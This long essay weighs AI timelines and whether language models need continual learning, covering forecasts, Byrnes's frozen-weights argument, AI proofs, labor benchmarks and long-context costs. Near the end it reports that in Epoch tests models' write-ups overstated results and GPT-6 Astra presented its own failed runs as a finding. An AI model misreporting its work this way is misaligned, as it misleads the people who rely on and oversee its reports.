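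Since that conversation, several forecasters have moved their dates closer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. In 2025, one of that scenario's authors had pushed the median date back by a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz adds that forecasters should have moved earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. The forecasters changed their dates because research sped up, but the pace of research does not show how much is left to discover.

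### Why a new paradigm need not mean a long wait

Many sceptics argue that AGI is far away because language models can't become AGI and a new paradigm must come first. In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants both premises but disputes the conclusion. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again, to the nine years since the transformer appeared in 2017. This suggests another nine years until an advance of the same size, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

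Alexander gives only the results, but the formula behind them is short. Let $T$ be the number of years since the last advance, and suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than $t$ years exactly when that share is smaller than $T/(T+t)$, so

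$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

With $T = 9$ and $t = 3$, the chance of no advance within three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an advance is 25%. That chance rises to 50% at nine years. If AGI needs something as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then $T = 16$ and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. The formula also gives a one-in-ten chance that the successor to the transformer takes more than 81 years.

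The rule's estimate depends heavily on which event it counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the chatbots of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. Counting from 2024, the even-odds wait is two years. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, it is 59. The rule would also have done badly at some points in the past. In 2009 it would have given a successor to the perceptron about a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. In 2018 it would have given even odds of another transformer-sized advance by 2019. The rule is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only one date. A few misses don't refute a rule about probabilities, but these show how little information it uses.

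Alexander argues that even if good ideas get harder to find, growth in the number of researchers has tended to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI researchers have multiplied unusually fast, and AI itself will soon add to their number, so Alexander treats that interval as an upper bound on the wait for the next advance. A new idea would also spread faster than the transformer did, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computing power now exists. Reasoning models are a partial counterexample, since they took OpenAI about two years despite its computing power.

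The larger problem is that the rule predicts only some advance as important as the transformer, while AGI may need a specific one. The next big idea might make models ten times cheaper to run without helping them learn a client's taste.

Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If that stopped, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* similarly took o1 as a sign that the leading companies can change their methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns. O'Neill's history of pretraining and reinforcement learning also fits this view.

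This explanation works better for a slowing trend than for a missing ability. Companies already want continual learning, so its absence can't be due to a lack of interest. If a finished solution existed, somebody would probably be selling it.

### Why the number of breakthroughs matters

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling might be enough to reach AGI but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Whether the number is one or two changes the forecast considerably, which people often overlook when they say AGI is "a few breakthroughs away."

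Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average rate of one every three years, and that each one supplies the next thing on the list. The average number in five years is $m = 5/3$, and the chance of getting at least $k$ of them is

$$P(N \ge k) = 1 - e^{-m}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{m^i}{i!}.$$

The probability of having all the needed breakthroughs by the early 2030s is 81% if there is one, 50% if there are two and 9% if there are four. Two people who agree completely about how fast the field moves can therefore make opposite forecasts if one thinks a single breakthrough is missing and the other thinks four are.

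The rate of breakthroughs is also uncertain. Alexander's list has four landmarks from 2010 to 2024, which is closer to one every four years than one every three. If AI sped up discovery as much as METR found it had sped up Anthropic's well-defined work, a rate of one every three years would double to one every 18 months.

| Average time between breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed | Four needed |
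|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 71% | 36% | 4% |
| 3 years | 81% | 50% | 9% |
| 18 months | 96% | 85% | 43% |

*Chance of getting all the breakthroughs needed within five years.*

Faster research changes the forecast most for people who think AI needs the most new ideas. Doubling the speed of research raises the probability by 15 percentage points for someone who thinks one idea is missing, but from remote to nearly even for someone who thinks four are. This is roughly how Patel could bring the date forward by years while keeping the same low opinion of current models.

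The doubling is the most doubtful number here, because METR measured work whose goal somebody had already specified. O'Neill distinguishes this from open-ended work, in which the researcher has to choose the goal, and gives the origin of GPT as an example. DeepMind was then trying to reach intelligence through games, but Alec Radford at OpenAI decided to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. An automated researcher could not have learned from any existing score that it should make that switch. If continual learning needs a decision like that, research could run twice as fast for years without bringing it any closer.

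## The case that language models with fixed weights cannot learn as people do

A stronger claim is that no training recipe will let a language model learn as people do while its weights stay frozen. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued for it in detail in a March 2026 post. Yann LeCun's better-known objection, that small errors compound as a model writes, concerns reliability instead. If Byrnes is right, a longer context window will not produce Amodei's "country of geniuses".

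### What a frozen model would have to copy

Byrnes gives three examples of what he considers real continual learning: the deep Q network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games; AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself; and the human brain. In each, an update rule keeps changing the weights (or the brain's equivalent), and the learner becomes more competent the longer it runs. It can start from nothing, build on what it has already learned and discover strategies nobody has shown it.

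By this standard, remembering a client's preferences is only keeping track of information. Byrnes contrasts this with a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35. He argues that no set of notes would let the teenager skip those twenty years, and that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

The main argument starts from the fact that pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Byrnes imagines a developer training a transformer to predict a deep Q network's moves while that network learns the game Breakout over a million updates. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it keep playing by choosing the most likely next move. Byrnes accepts that it might play well, but he doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it used strategies it had never seen, as a real deep Q network could.

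The learning algorithm that trained the transformer has stopped running. The transformer would now have to carry out a different one internally, the deep Q network's update rule. In a frozen model, only the activations can change. These are the temporary numbers its layers compute as they process text, and they would have to stand in for a second neural network and for millions of changes to that network's weights.

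An ideal imitator could manage this by searching through every possible program until it found the deep Q network's own code, which explains the data best. But training a transformer searches only through what its layers can compute. Byrnes thinks that in practice the only way to find out what millions of updates produce is to perform them, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

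Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data.

Some readers objected that current models also go through reinforcement learning, so they are no longer pure imitators. Byrnes replied that he doubts any kind of training, not just imitation, can teach a frozen network to learn over the long run. One reader thought the post should have blamed the transformer's architecture from the start, because the limit would apply whatever method produced the weights.

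### Linear algebra and the number of layers

In the discussion under the post, Byrnes described an experiment that nobody has run. A developer would remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it. The developer would then put linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask the model difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail.

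His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what multiplying by a matrix does, and that requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student needs weeks or months, and her brain changes as she studies, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. Her notes help her because she has changed, so if she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would still have weeks of work ahead.

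A frozen model has to make sense of the page each time it produces a token, and it has a fixed number of layers in which to do so. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ stand for the activations that layer $l$ computes at position $t$ in the text. In a standard transformer,

$$h_t^{(l)} = f_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\right).$$

Each layer can use information from the whole text, but only what the layer below computed there. For example, nothing passes directly from layer 7 at an earlier word to layer 4 at a later one. A model with $L$ layers can therefore perform only about $L$ steps that each depend on the previous one before it produces its next token. A longer text gives the model more to process in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of dependent steps it can perform.

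With a hundred layers, that means about a hundred links, compared with the million updates in the Breakout example. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He thinks future models might match what a sealed room of human geniuses could do in a minute, since people can't form many new concepts in a minute either, but he doubts the models could match what those people could do in a hundred years.

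He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models tend to fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very new or get lost in a company's unusual private code. These observations fit his account, but they also fit a simpler one, that models do best at the kinds of work they have been trained on most.

### What text and stored activations can carry

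One commenter pointed out in reply that each token a model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the next step can build on a conclusion that took all $L$ layers to reach. Over $T$ tokens, the model can perform up to $T \times L$ layer computations in sequence. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer.

The weakness is that each step passes on little information. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the layers that produced it may have computed many thousands of numbers.

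The commenter thinks stored activations could make up for some of this. A model keeps activations for the text it has already processed and uses them to compute later tokens. For example, it might work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to itself. The activations stored at the end of that explanation could then hold a compact version of the concept, and using them would be much like using updated weights. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may never teach it. Reinforcement learning could teach it, though inefficiently, because on a long task it rewards any habit of writing that helps the model later.

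Byrnes answered that the textbooks already explain what a matrix is. He argued that the model's notes only add more text of the same kind, which the model processes with the same weights and number of layers as before. He doesn't believe any text could enable a model never trained on linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in one forward pass.

The commenter replied that training could make the notes much better than a textbook. The model could learn to build analogies from things it already understands, write several explanations of the same idea, and look for another when one doesn't help. Still, the commenter became a little less confident that near-future models could do this.

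Byrnes's answer works well against notes that merely repeat an explanation, but less well against notes that save the reader some thinking. Working out how to multiply two matrices may take a long chain of reasoning, but once someone has written down the procedure, a model can follow it in a later pass without repeating that reasoning. The disagreement is then about how much of a new subject a model can reduce to procedures and definitions simple enough to use afresh each time, and neither side has measured that.

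Another reader asked what would happen if designers fed the last layer's activations from the previous token into the first layer. The weights would then need to contain only a rule for learning, and the activations could gradually accumulate knowledge of the subject. Byrnes agrees that a network that carried forward a billion numbers could in principle simulate a billion changing weights. But he thinks training would never produce such a network, and that it would need vastly more computing power than ordinary learning. He also grants that a language model can compute anything in a trivial sense, because it can follow the steps of a general-purpose computer in its context window. The limit he argues for is therefore a practical one, and experiments could weaken his case.

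Some researchers have tried experiments close to the Breakout example, using a method called algorithm distillation. They train a transformer on the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents, then test whether it can improve with its weights frozen. Byrnes suspects that the transformer often just copies what the agents eventually learned. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video-game boss might then do it in two, having learned how to beat the boss rather than how to learn. Byrnes proposes testing this by cutting off the training data before the agents reach their best play and seeing whether the transformer keeps improving.

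A reader who had offered one of these papers as a counterexample conceded misreading its main graph. The reader also pointed to OmniRL, which was trained on computer-generated tasks and can adapt to new ones, but doesn't beat good agents trained specifically for them. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and with its weights frozen, the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. So a frozen network can run a learning rule for longer than it did in training, but this rule needs little more than a running tally for each machine.

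Byrnes's theory is also hard to test. One reader observed that ten years ago the same reasoning might have ruled out AI doing eight-hour programming tasks, since a person learns a lot about unfamiliar code in eight hours. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but a defender of the theory can explain almost any success by saying that the model recombined things it already knew.

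### Systems that retrain themselves

Byrnes's argument does not apply to a model that repeatedly trains on its own best outputs, because its weights change. Such a model would be a continual learner by his definition, whether or not it learned much. Another researcher, who had long argued that in-context learning would not be enough, said that this view had made their predictions worse. They now lean slightly towards thinking that somewhat cleverer fine-tuning between sessions, or training on the model's own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning.

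Models can already carry out some of this training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague instruction, handled the post-training (the training that follows pretraining) of a smaller model, Luna, by itself. Byrnes's main argument is consistent with a frozen model doing the same for its own successor.

Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. He left this doubt out of the post, and when a reader challenged it with a recent result, he answered, "Time will tell!" He warned readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't lead to superintelligence.

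The commenter who defended stored activations also suggested that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra. The models' weights already contain the well-developed concepts of statistics, machine learning and computer science. If those concepts are enough to make the next advance, models with fixed weights could help build their replacements, systems that can learn.

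### A world larger than any training set

Rich Sutton reaches a similar conclusion from the complexity of the world. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed, his former student and now co-founder of their company Oak Lab, explain the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent's mind. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. A learner can therefore only approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of it the learner is dealing with.

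Suppose an assistant can remember the habits of only 100 clients in a market of 10,000. It does best by remembering its current clients and updating that set as its work changes, because no fixed set of 100 would do as well for long.

Researchers have tried to make this idea precise. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a good test environment, extra capacity should always help, and the best agent with any finite capacity should never stop learning. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) places the agent inside the environment, so that the agent is always smaller than the world, no matter how large it is. Changing the weights is not enough in this setting, since ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting in the paper's experiments.

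Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed responded by asking how many engineers it took to build those simulators and to correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. He wants the agent to make those corrections itself. He argues that for a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what the right practice data is.

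The argument gives good reason to think that a useful agent has to keep adapting, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's weights must change. A model with fixed weights also adapts to its part of the world when it reads a new client's files. Javed accepts that the context can hold some of what an agent learns, but says the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. To show that notes in the context could never support this kind of relearning, he would need something like Byrnes's argument.

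Javed also says that the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them is "totally missing in our current systems". Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, because its rules are known in advance and a computer can check each step. An agent in the physical world has to discover the rules as well.

### Whether the mathematics of 2026 needed new concepts

These views imply that a frozen model can combine the concepts in its training data but can't invent new ones and build on them. Famous open problems looked like a hard test of this claim because many mathematicians expected the solutions to require new ideas.

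One such result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some positive constant $c$. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

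Specialists had based many other results on this hypothesis, so the models contradicted what experts assumed and did more than imitate them. It is less clear that the models formed a new concept. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the main idea was not far from what they already knew.

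The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed, provides better evidence about concepts. It was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and human experts have worked through it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. It partly used techniques developed by Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Byrnes's theory allows for this kind of success.

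The full Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

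In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that in October the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI. In March Tao had said that such a problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. So far the proof looks more like the second.

Zador compared the Riemann proof with four other Lean proofs by sorting their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. That supports the idea that AI searches more widely than people do. But Zador's method assigns every step to an existing field, so it could not have detected a new field.

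Alpöge's account leaves more room for new ideas. In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he was combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them "new and shocking". He says he guided the work to the right version of the problem, and Claude then went far ahead of him, with suggestions that left him in awe. The letter doesn't make clear who first had each idea, and no one has read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The view that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics is therefore provisional.

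The proof's length is some evidence against the broadest version of Byrnes's prediction that models will "crash and burn" when their context contains many interrelated concepts that were absent from the training data. A proof of 17 million lines must define and use many intermediate objects, and a model that failed whenever the definitions were unfamiliar would have struggled to write it. But the definitions may be built from familiar parts, and Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model can keep trying until something passes. Byrnes makes a similar point about AI mathematics in general, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker.

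These results show that some of the most famous open problems were within reach of language models. But in each case people had already stated the problem and supplied most or all of the concepts. Founding a new field, as Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann helped to do with linear algebra, would be a closer test of what Byrnes doubts.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to this in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

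The result fits Byrnes's theory, because the models did badly when the idea they needed was missing from their training data. It also counts against the hope that existing concepts will be enough to automate AI research. But it covers one method and two models, and most human researchers would also fail to invent a particular method on demand.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better, but still didn't fully solve the task. If the missing concept had been the only obstacle, knowing it should have been enough, so part of the difficulty must be turning an idea into a method that works. The newer models may also have been more capable in general, so it's hard to tell how much knowing the method helped.

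## Whether transformative AI needs learning on the job

AI might transform the economy even if frozen models can never learn as people do. Amodei told Patel that he expects AI companies to earn trillions of dollars a year even if their models lack that ability, but Patel doubts that such models would change the world very much.

Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a large change. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, so $3 trillion in AI revenue would equal about 6% of wages. AI may cost much less than a person for the same work, so its share of the work could be larger. Even so, AI companies could earn trillions while most people kept their jobs, which would fall short of another industrial revolution.

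### Code as a written memory

Amodei's main evidence comes from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and he rarely hears users complain that Claude Code lacks the familiarity of someone who has worked at their company for a year. A new programmer might need six months to learn a large codebase, but the model reads it into the context window and starts work.

Patel replied that programming is a special case because the codebase is "an external scaffold of memory". It records most of what earlier programmers decided, and few other jobs leave such a complete record. Patel thinks this is why AI progressed so quickly in coding.

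Amodei took this as support for his own view. If reading the code is enough, then in this case a model could get from its context window what would otherwise take six months of learning on the job. So the two mostly agree about coding, but they disagree about how many other jobs resemble it, or could if people wrote more down.

Another advantage of code is that an agent can run it and see within seconds whether a change works. An agent that can get new corrections this quickly has less need to remember last month's. The mathematical results of 2026 came from a field with both advantages, since mathematicians publish their work and a computer can check a proof. Success in these two fields is therefore weak evidence about jobs with poor records and slow feedback.

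Even a codebase may leave out things a developer needs to know. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt more productive with AI tools, but by Patel's account they got about 20% less done. One explanation is that they knew things about the code that the models could not learn by reading it. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", and METR later found that the company's pace of development had doubled, which supports him. The study Patel cited also tested models that are now several generations old.

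### What a video editor learns in six months

Patel chose video editing as a test case because he knows the job well enough to judge the answers. He said his editors spend months learning what the audience likes, what he likes, and how to make trade-offs between aims. The last two rows of the table list other things almost any editor would have to learn.

| What the editor learns | Where a record might exist | What the record leaves out |
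|---|---|---|
| What the audience likes | Viewing figures, comments, social media | Why people stopped watching |
| What Patel likes | Past episodes, and drafts with his changes | His reasons, unless he gave them |
| How to trade off aims, such as pace against a guest's full argument | The finished episodes | The versions nobody made |
| How the show runs, such as whom to ask and which deadlines are firm | Often nowhere, but someone could write it down in an afternoon | Very little |
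| When to cut | The edits themselves | Most of the skill |

Most of this leaves some trace, which supports Amodei's view that the AI would study the traces and ask the staff about the rest. Much of the text would fit in a context window. If the show published one three-hour interview a week, at 150 words a minute, six months of transcripts would come to about 700,000 words. The footage and the discarded drafts would take far more room.

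Turning the traces into the skill is harder. A human editor learns partly by making a cut, hearing that Patel dislikes it and trying again. Patel may not know that he dislikes a certain kind of cut until he sees one, so asking him in advance wouldn't help. An agent could make the same attempts and keep notes on his reactions, but what it learned would depend on how much those notes can hold. Patel found that even on the simpler task of picking the best clips from a transcript, models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" and never got better.

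In a test close to this case, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new hire would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. For one task, designing a graphic, they received many examples of Epoch's style. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

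The model had examples of the house style and still missed something the designer knew. This supports Patel's argument, although the designer may just have been better at design. The researchers also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now gets it right on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. So without learning on the job, a model can already do some of what a new employee has to pick up.

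### Freelance projects for an unfamiliar client

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do paid work for a client they have never worked with. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. They bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project consists of the brief, any files needed for the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

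An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce something that looked unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The agents' failures had little to do with a lack of experience with the client. Evaluators marked 46% of all the agents' submissions as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

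Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the increase up to July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had stronger software around them. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that a separate agent now acted as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, took screenshots, checked each point of the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50.

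This arrangement gives an agent feedback during a project, and the Center for AI Safety credits it with turning extra spending into better work. But the agent keeps none of that feedback for its next client. An AI critic is also a poor substitute for a human one. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with AI, the AI overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so an agent that learned on the job from such evaluations would learn to treat bad work as good.

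The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence for part of Amodei's case, because agents achieved it with no previous experience of the client. It is much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on long acquaintance. Scale AI describes the projects as "complete, self-contained", and the researchers took the brief and files from the person who had done the job so that nothing necessary was missing. They left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. They also told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and set aside their personal preferences, whereas a video editor spends months learning one person's preferences.

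Like the agent, a freelancer on a short project is often a newcomer, so the index mostly compares one newcomer with another. An agent could score 100% and still do worse than an employee with five years in the job.

Companies might respond by dividing more of their work into self-contained projects that an agent could do from a good brief, written by people who know the business. That could automate a great deal of work without continual learning. But companies would still depend on employees who had learned on the job, and writing a complete brief can take a large part of the effort in a project.

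### Where agents fall short at companies

Surveys of users give some support to the idea that context is what agents lack. Tilo (2026), in *Why are your AI projects failing?*, reports on a survey of executives and employees by the firm Latch. Among respondents whose AI projects had fallen short, only 8% mainly blamed technology that wasn't capable enough. Latch attributes 57% of the failures to missing context, a figure that combines three answers:

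- 27% said information was inaccurate, incomplete or unavailable.
- 17% said the system didn't understand how the work is done.
- 13% said the AI couldn't connect to existing business systems.

Only the 17% clearly resembles the problem Patel describes. A company can fix missing files and broken connections with ordinary engineering, without a model that learns on the job. Users may also misjudge the cause, since a model that overlooks a document can look much like one that never received it. Latch itself appears to sell automation, which would give it a reason to blame the customer's records. Tilo gives no sample size.

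The survey's answers about documentation are more relevant to Patel's point about code. Only 22% of respondents said their written instructions completely match how people actually do the work, and 24% said that exceptions and human judgement were a barrier to automating more of it. If those figures are roughly right, most offices have no written record as complete as a codebase, and reading all their documents would not make an agent a competent employee.

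Among respondents whose organisations use AI automation, 73% said a person has to correct, redo or finish its work at least sometimes. A human assistant would learn from those corrections. The published figures don't separate repeated mistakes, which would point to a lack of learning, from new ones, which would point to a lack of skill or reliability.

Epoch's test included a failure that more context would probably not have prevented. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher should have caught this on their first day at Epoch. Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of the requirements for Epoch's staff, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A November follow-up, *How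 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that no model met the standard. Since nobody gave the models feedback and another try, as a manager would with a new employee, these tests can't show how much learning would have helped.

Companies may also be slow to use agents for reasons unrelated to what the agents can do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* lists legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks. Amodei similarly told Patel that start-ups adopt Claude Code months before large companies do, although both are buying the same easily installed product. Large companies have to get approval from their lawyers and security staff and then introduce it to thousands of developers.

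Patel called this explanation "cope". An AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and the company can copy a model it has already vetted, so taking on an AI worker should be easier than hiring a person. Yet companies hire people all the time. Amodei's comparison shows that bureaucracy causes delay, because the model is the same in both kinds of company. But it doesn't explain why Patel, who runs a small business and wants to use the models, still hires people for work that is entirely reading and writing text.

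### Giving up continual learning for safety

Amodei has also suggested that AI companies might choose not to close this gap. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat had asked him whether millions of agents would keep the values their developers gave them, especially once they were learning continuously. The interview was published on 12 February 2026 as *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?*, and the blog post *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) discusses it.

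Amodei replied that fixed weights have made this problem easier. Many things can go wrong because the agents meet a huge variety of situations, but "it's the same agent" each time. Learning on the job would bring new problems because an agent's values could change after its developer had tested it. Amodei was sceptical that continual learning is "necessarily needed", but added that "we don't know yet". Perhaps, he said, the way to make AI systems safe is "by not having them do continual learning". He could imagine an international agreement that ruled out this one path, and although he had a lot of doubts about such agreements, he thought this kind "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

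Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, but a company can develop something it would be willing to give up if everyone else did. If Amodei is right about the economy, countries could agree to forgo continual learning and still get most of the benefits of AI. If Patel is right, they would be giving up most of the value, and any country or company that broke the agreement would gain a large advantage.

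An agreement would also have to define what it banned. A ban on changing the weights after release would be fairly clear, but it would still allow an agent to accumulate notes. After six months of notes from one employer, that agent might behave quite differently from the one its developer tested, even though its weights were the same. A ban that also covered notes would rule out memory features that companies already sell.

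## Long context, written notes and retrieval as memory

Storing a model's memory as text has practical advantages over changing its weights. People can read a note, correct it or delete it, and thousands of customers can share one set of weights while each keeps separate notes. The method is limited by how much text a model can feasibly hold, how well it uses that text, and how good its notes are.

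### From a finished task to a stored note

Many companies already use a simpler form of this memory, called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the window. The collection doesn't grow from the agent's own experience, so the agent is no better at the job after a year.

The memory system in *Learning on the Job* adds the missing steps. Suppose an agent at a bank recommends the wrong credit card. After the conversation ends, the agent learns that it failed, and perhaps what it should have done. The agent's underlying model then writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", copying any important figures exactly. It also writes the question a future agent would probably ask when it needs the rule. Software rejects malicious or worthless notes, merges duplicates and saves the rest.

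When a similar customer arrives, the agent searches the store before it acts. The search ranks notes by relevance and by how useful earlier agents found them. Afterwards the agent rates the notes it used, and the software removes outdated notes and settles conflicts. The system ignores anything the agent tries to save during a conversation, because otherwise a confident mistake could enter the store before any feedback arrives.

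### What a long context costs

A long window needs so much chip memory because the chips store lists of numbers, called keys and values, that each layer of a transformer computes for every token. The model uses a token's key to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and the token's value holds the information passed on to them. Storing the keys and values avoids recomputing them for each new token. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads.

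Consider an illustrative model with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each key or value contains 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. The memory for one token is

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 0.25 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens need 246 GB, and the 100 million that Patel asked Amodei about need 25 TB. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. The first window would fill just over three of these chips and the second more than 300, for one user and without counting the weights.

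Longer text also takes longer to process because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the same fourfold increase for the resources that standard designs need. In tests with up to 15,000 words of context, *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found that moving data to and from memory became the bottleneck, which more computing power alone would not remove.

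Designers can reduce the numbers in the formula. In the example, groups of attention heads already share their keys and values, and giving each of the 64 heads its own would take eight times the memory. Storing each number in one byte would halve the total. If 50 of the 60 layers kept only the latest 4,000 tokens, a million-token window would need about 42 GB. With both of these last two changes, 100 million tokens would need about 2 TB, which is still eight times what the original design needs for a million. The changes can also reduce quality, because rounded numbers are less precise and a layer that keeps only recent tokens can't access older ones directly.

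Another saving comes from reusing the keys and values when an agent sends the same text again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, counts reused text at a tenth of the normal input price and text stored for the first time at 1.25 times that price. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million tokens, sending the same million tokens a hundred times would cost about $112 instead of $1,000.

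Agents can also replace old parts of a session with a summary, which developers call compaction. In one web-search test, Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to 10 million tokens in total but had it summarise when its context reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of its window.

Fable 5's context window holds a million tokens, and the developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic charges no extra for long contexts. A window of 100 million tokens was still a long way off in June.

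### How well models use a full window

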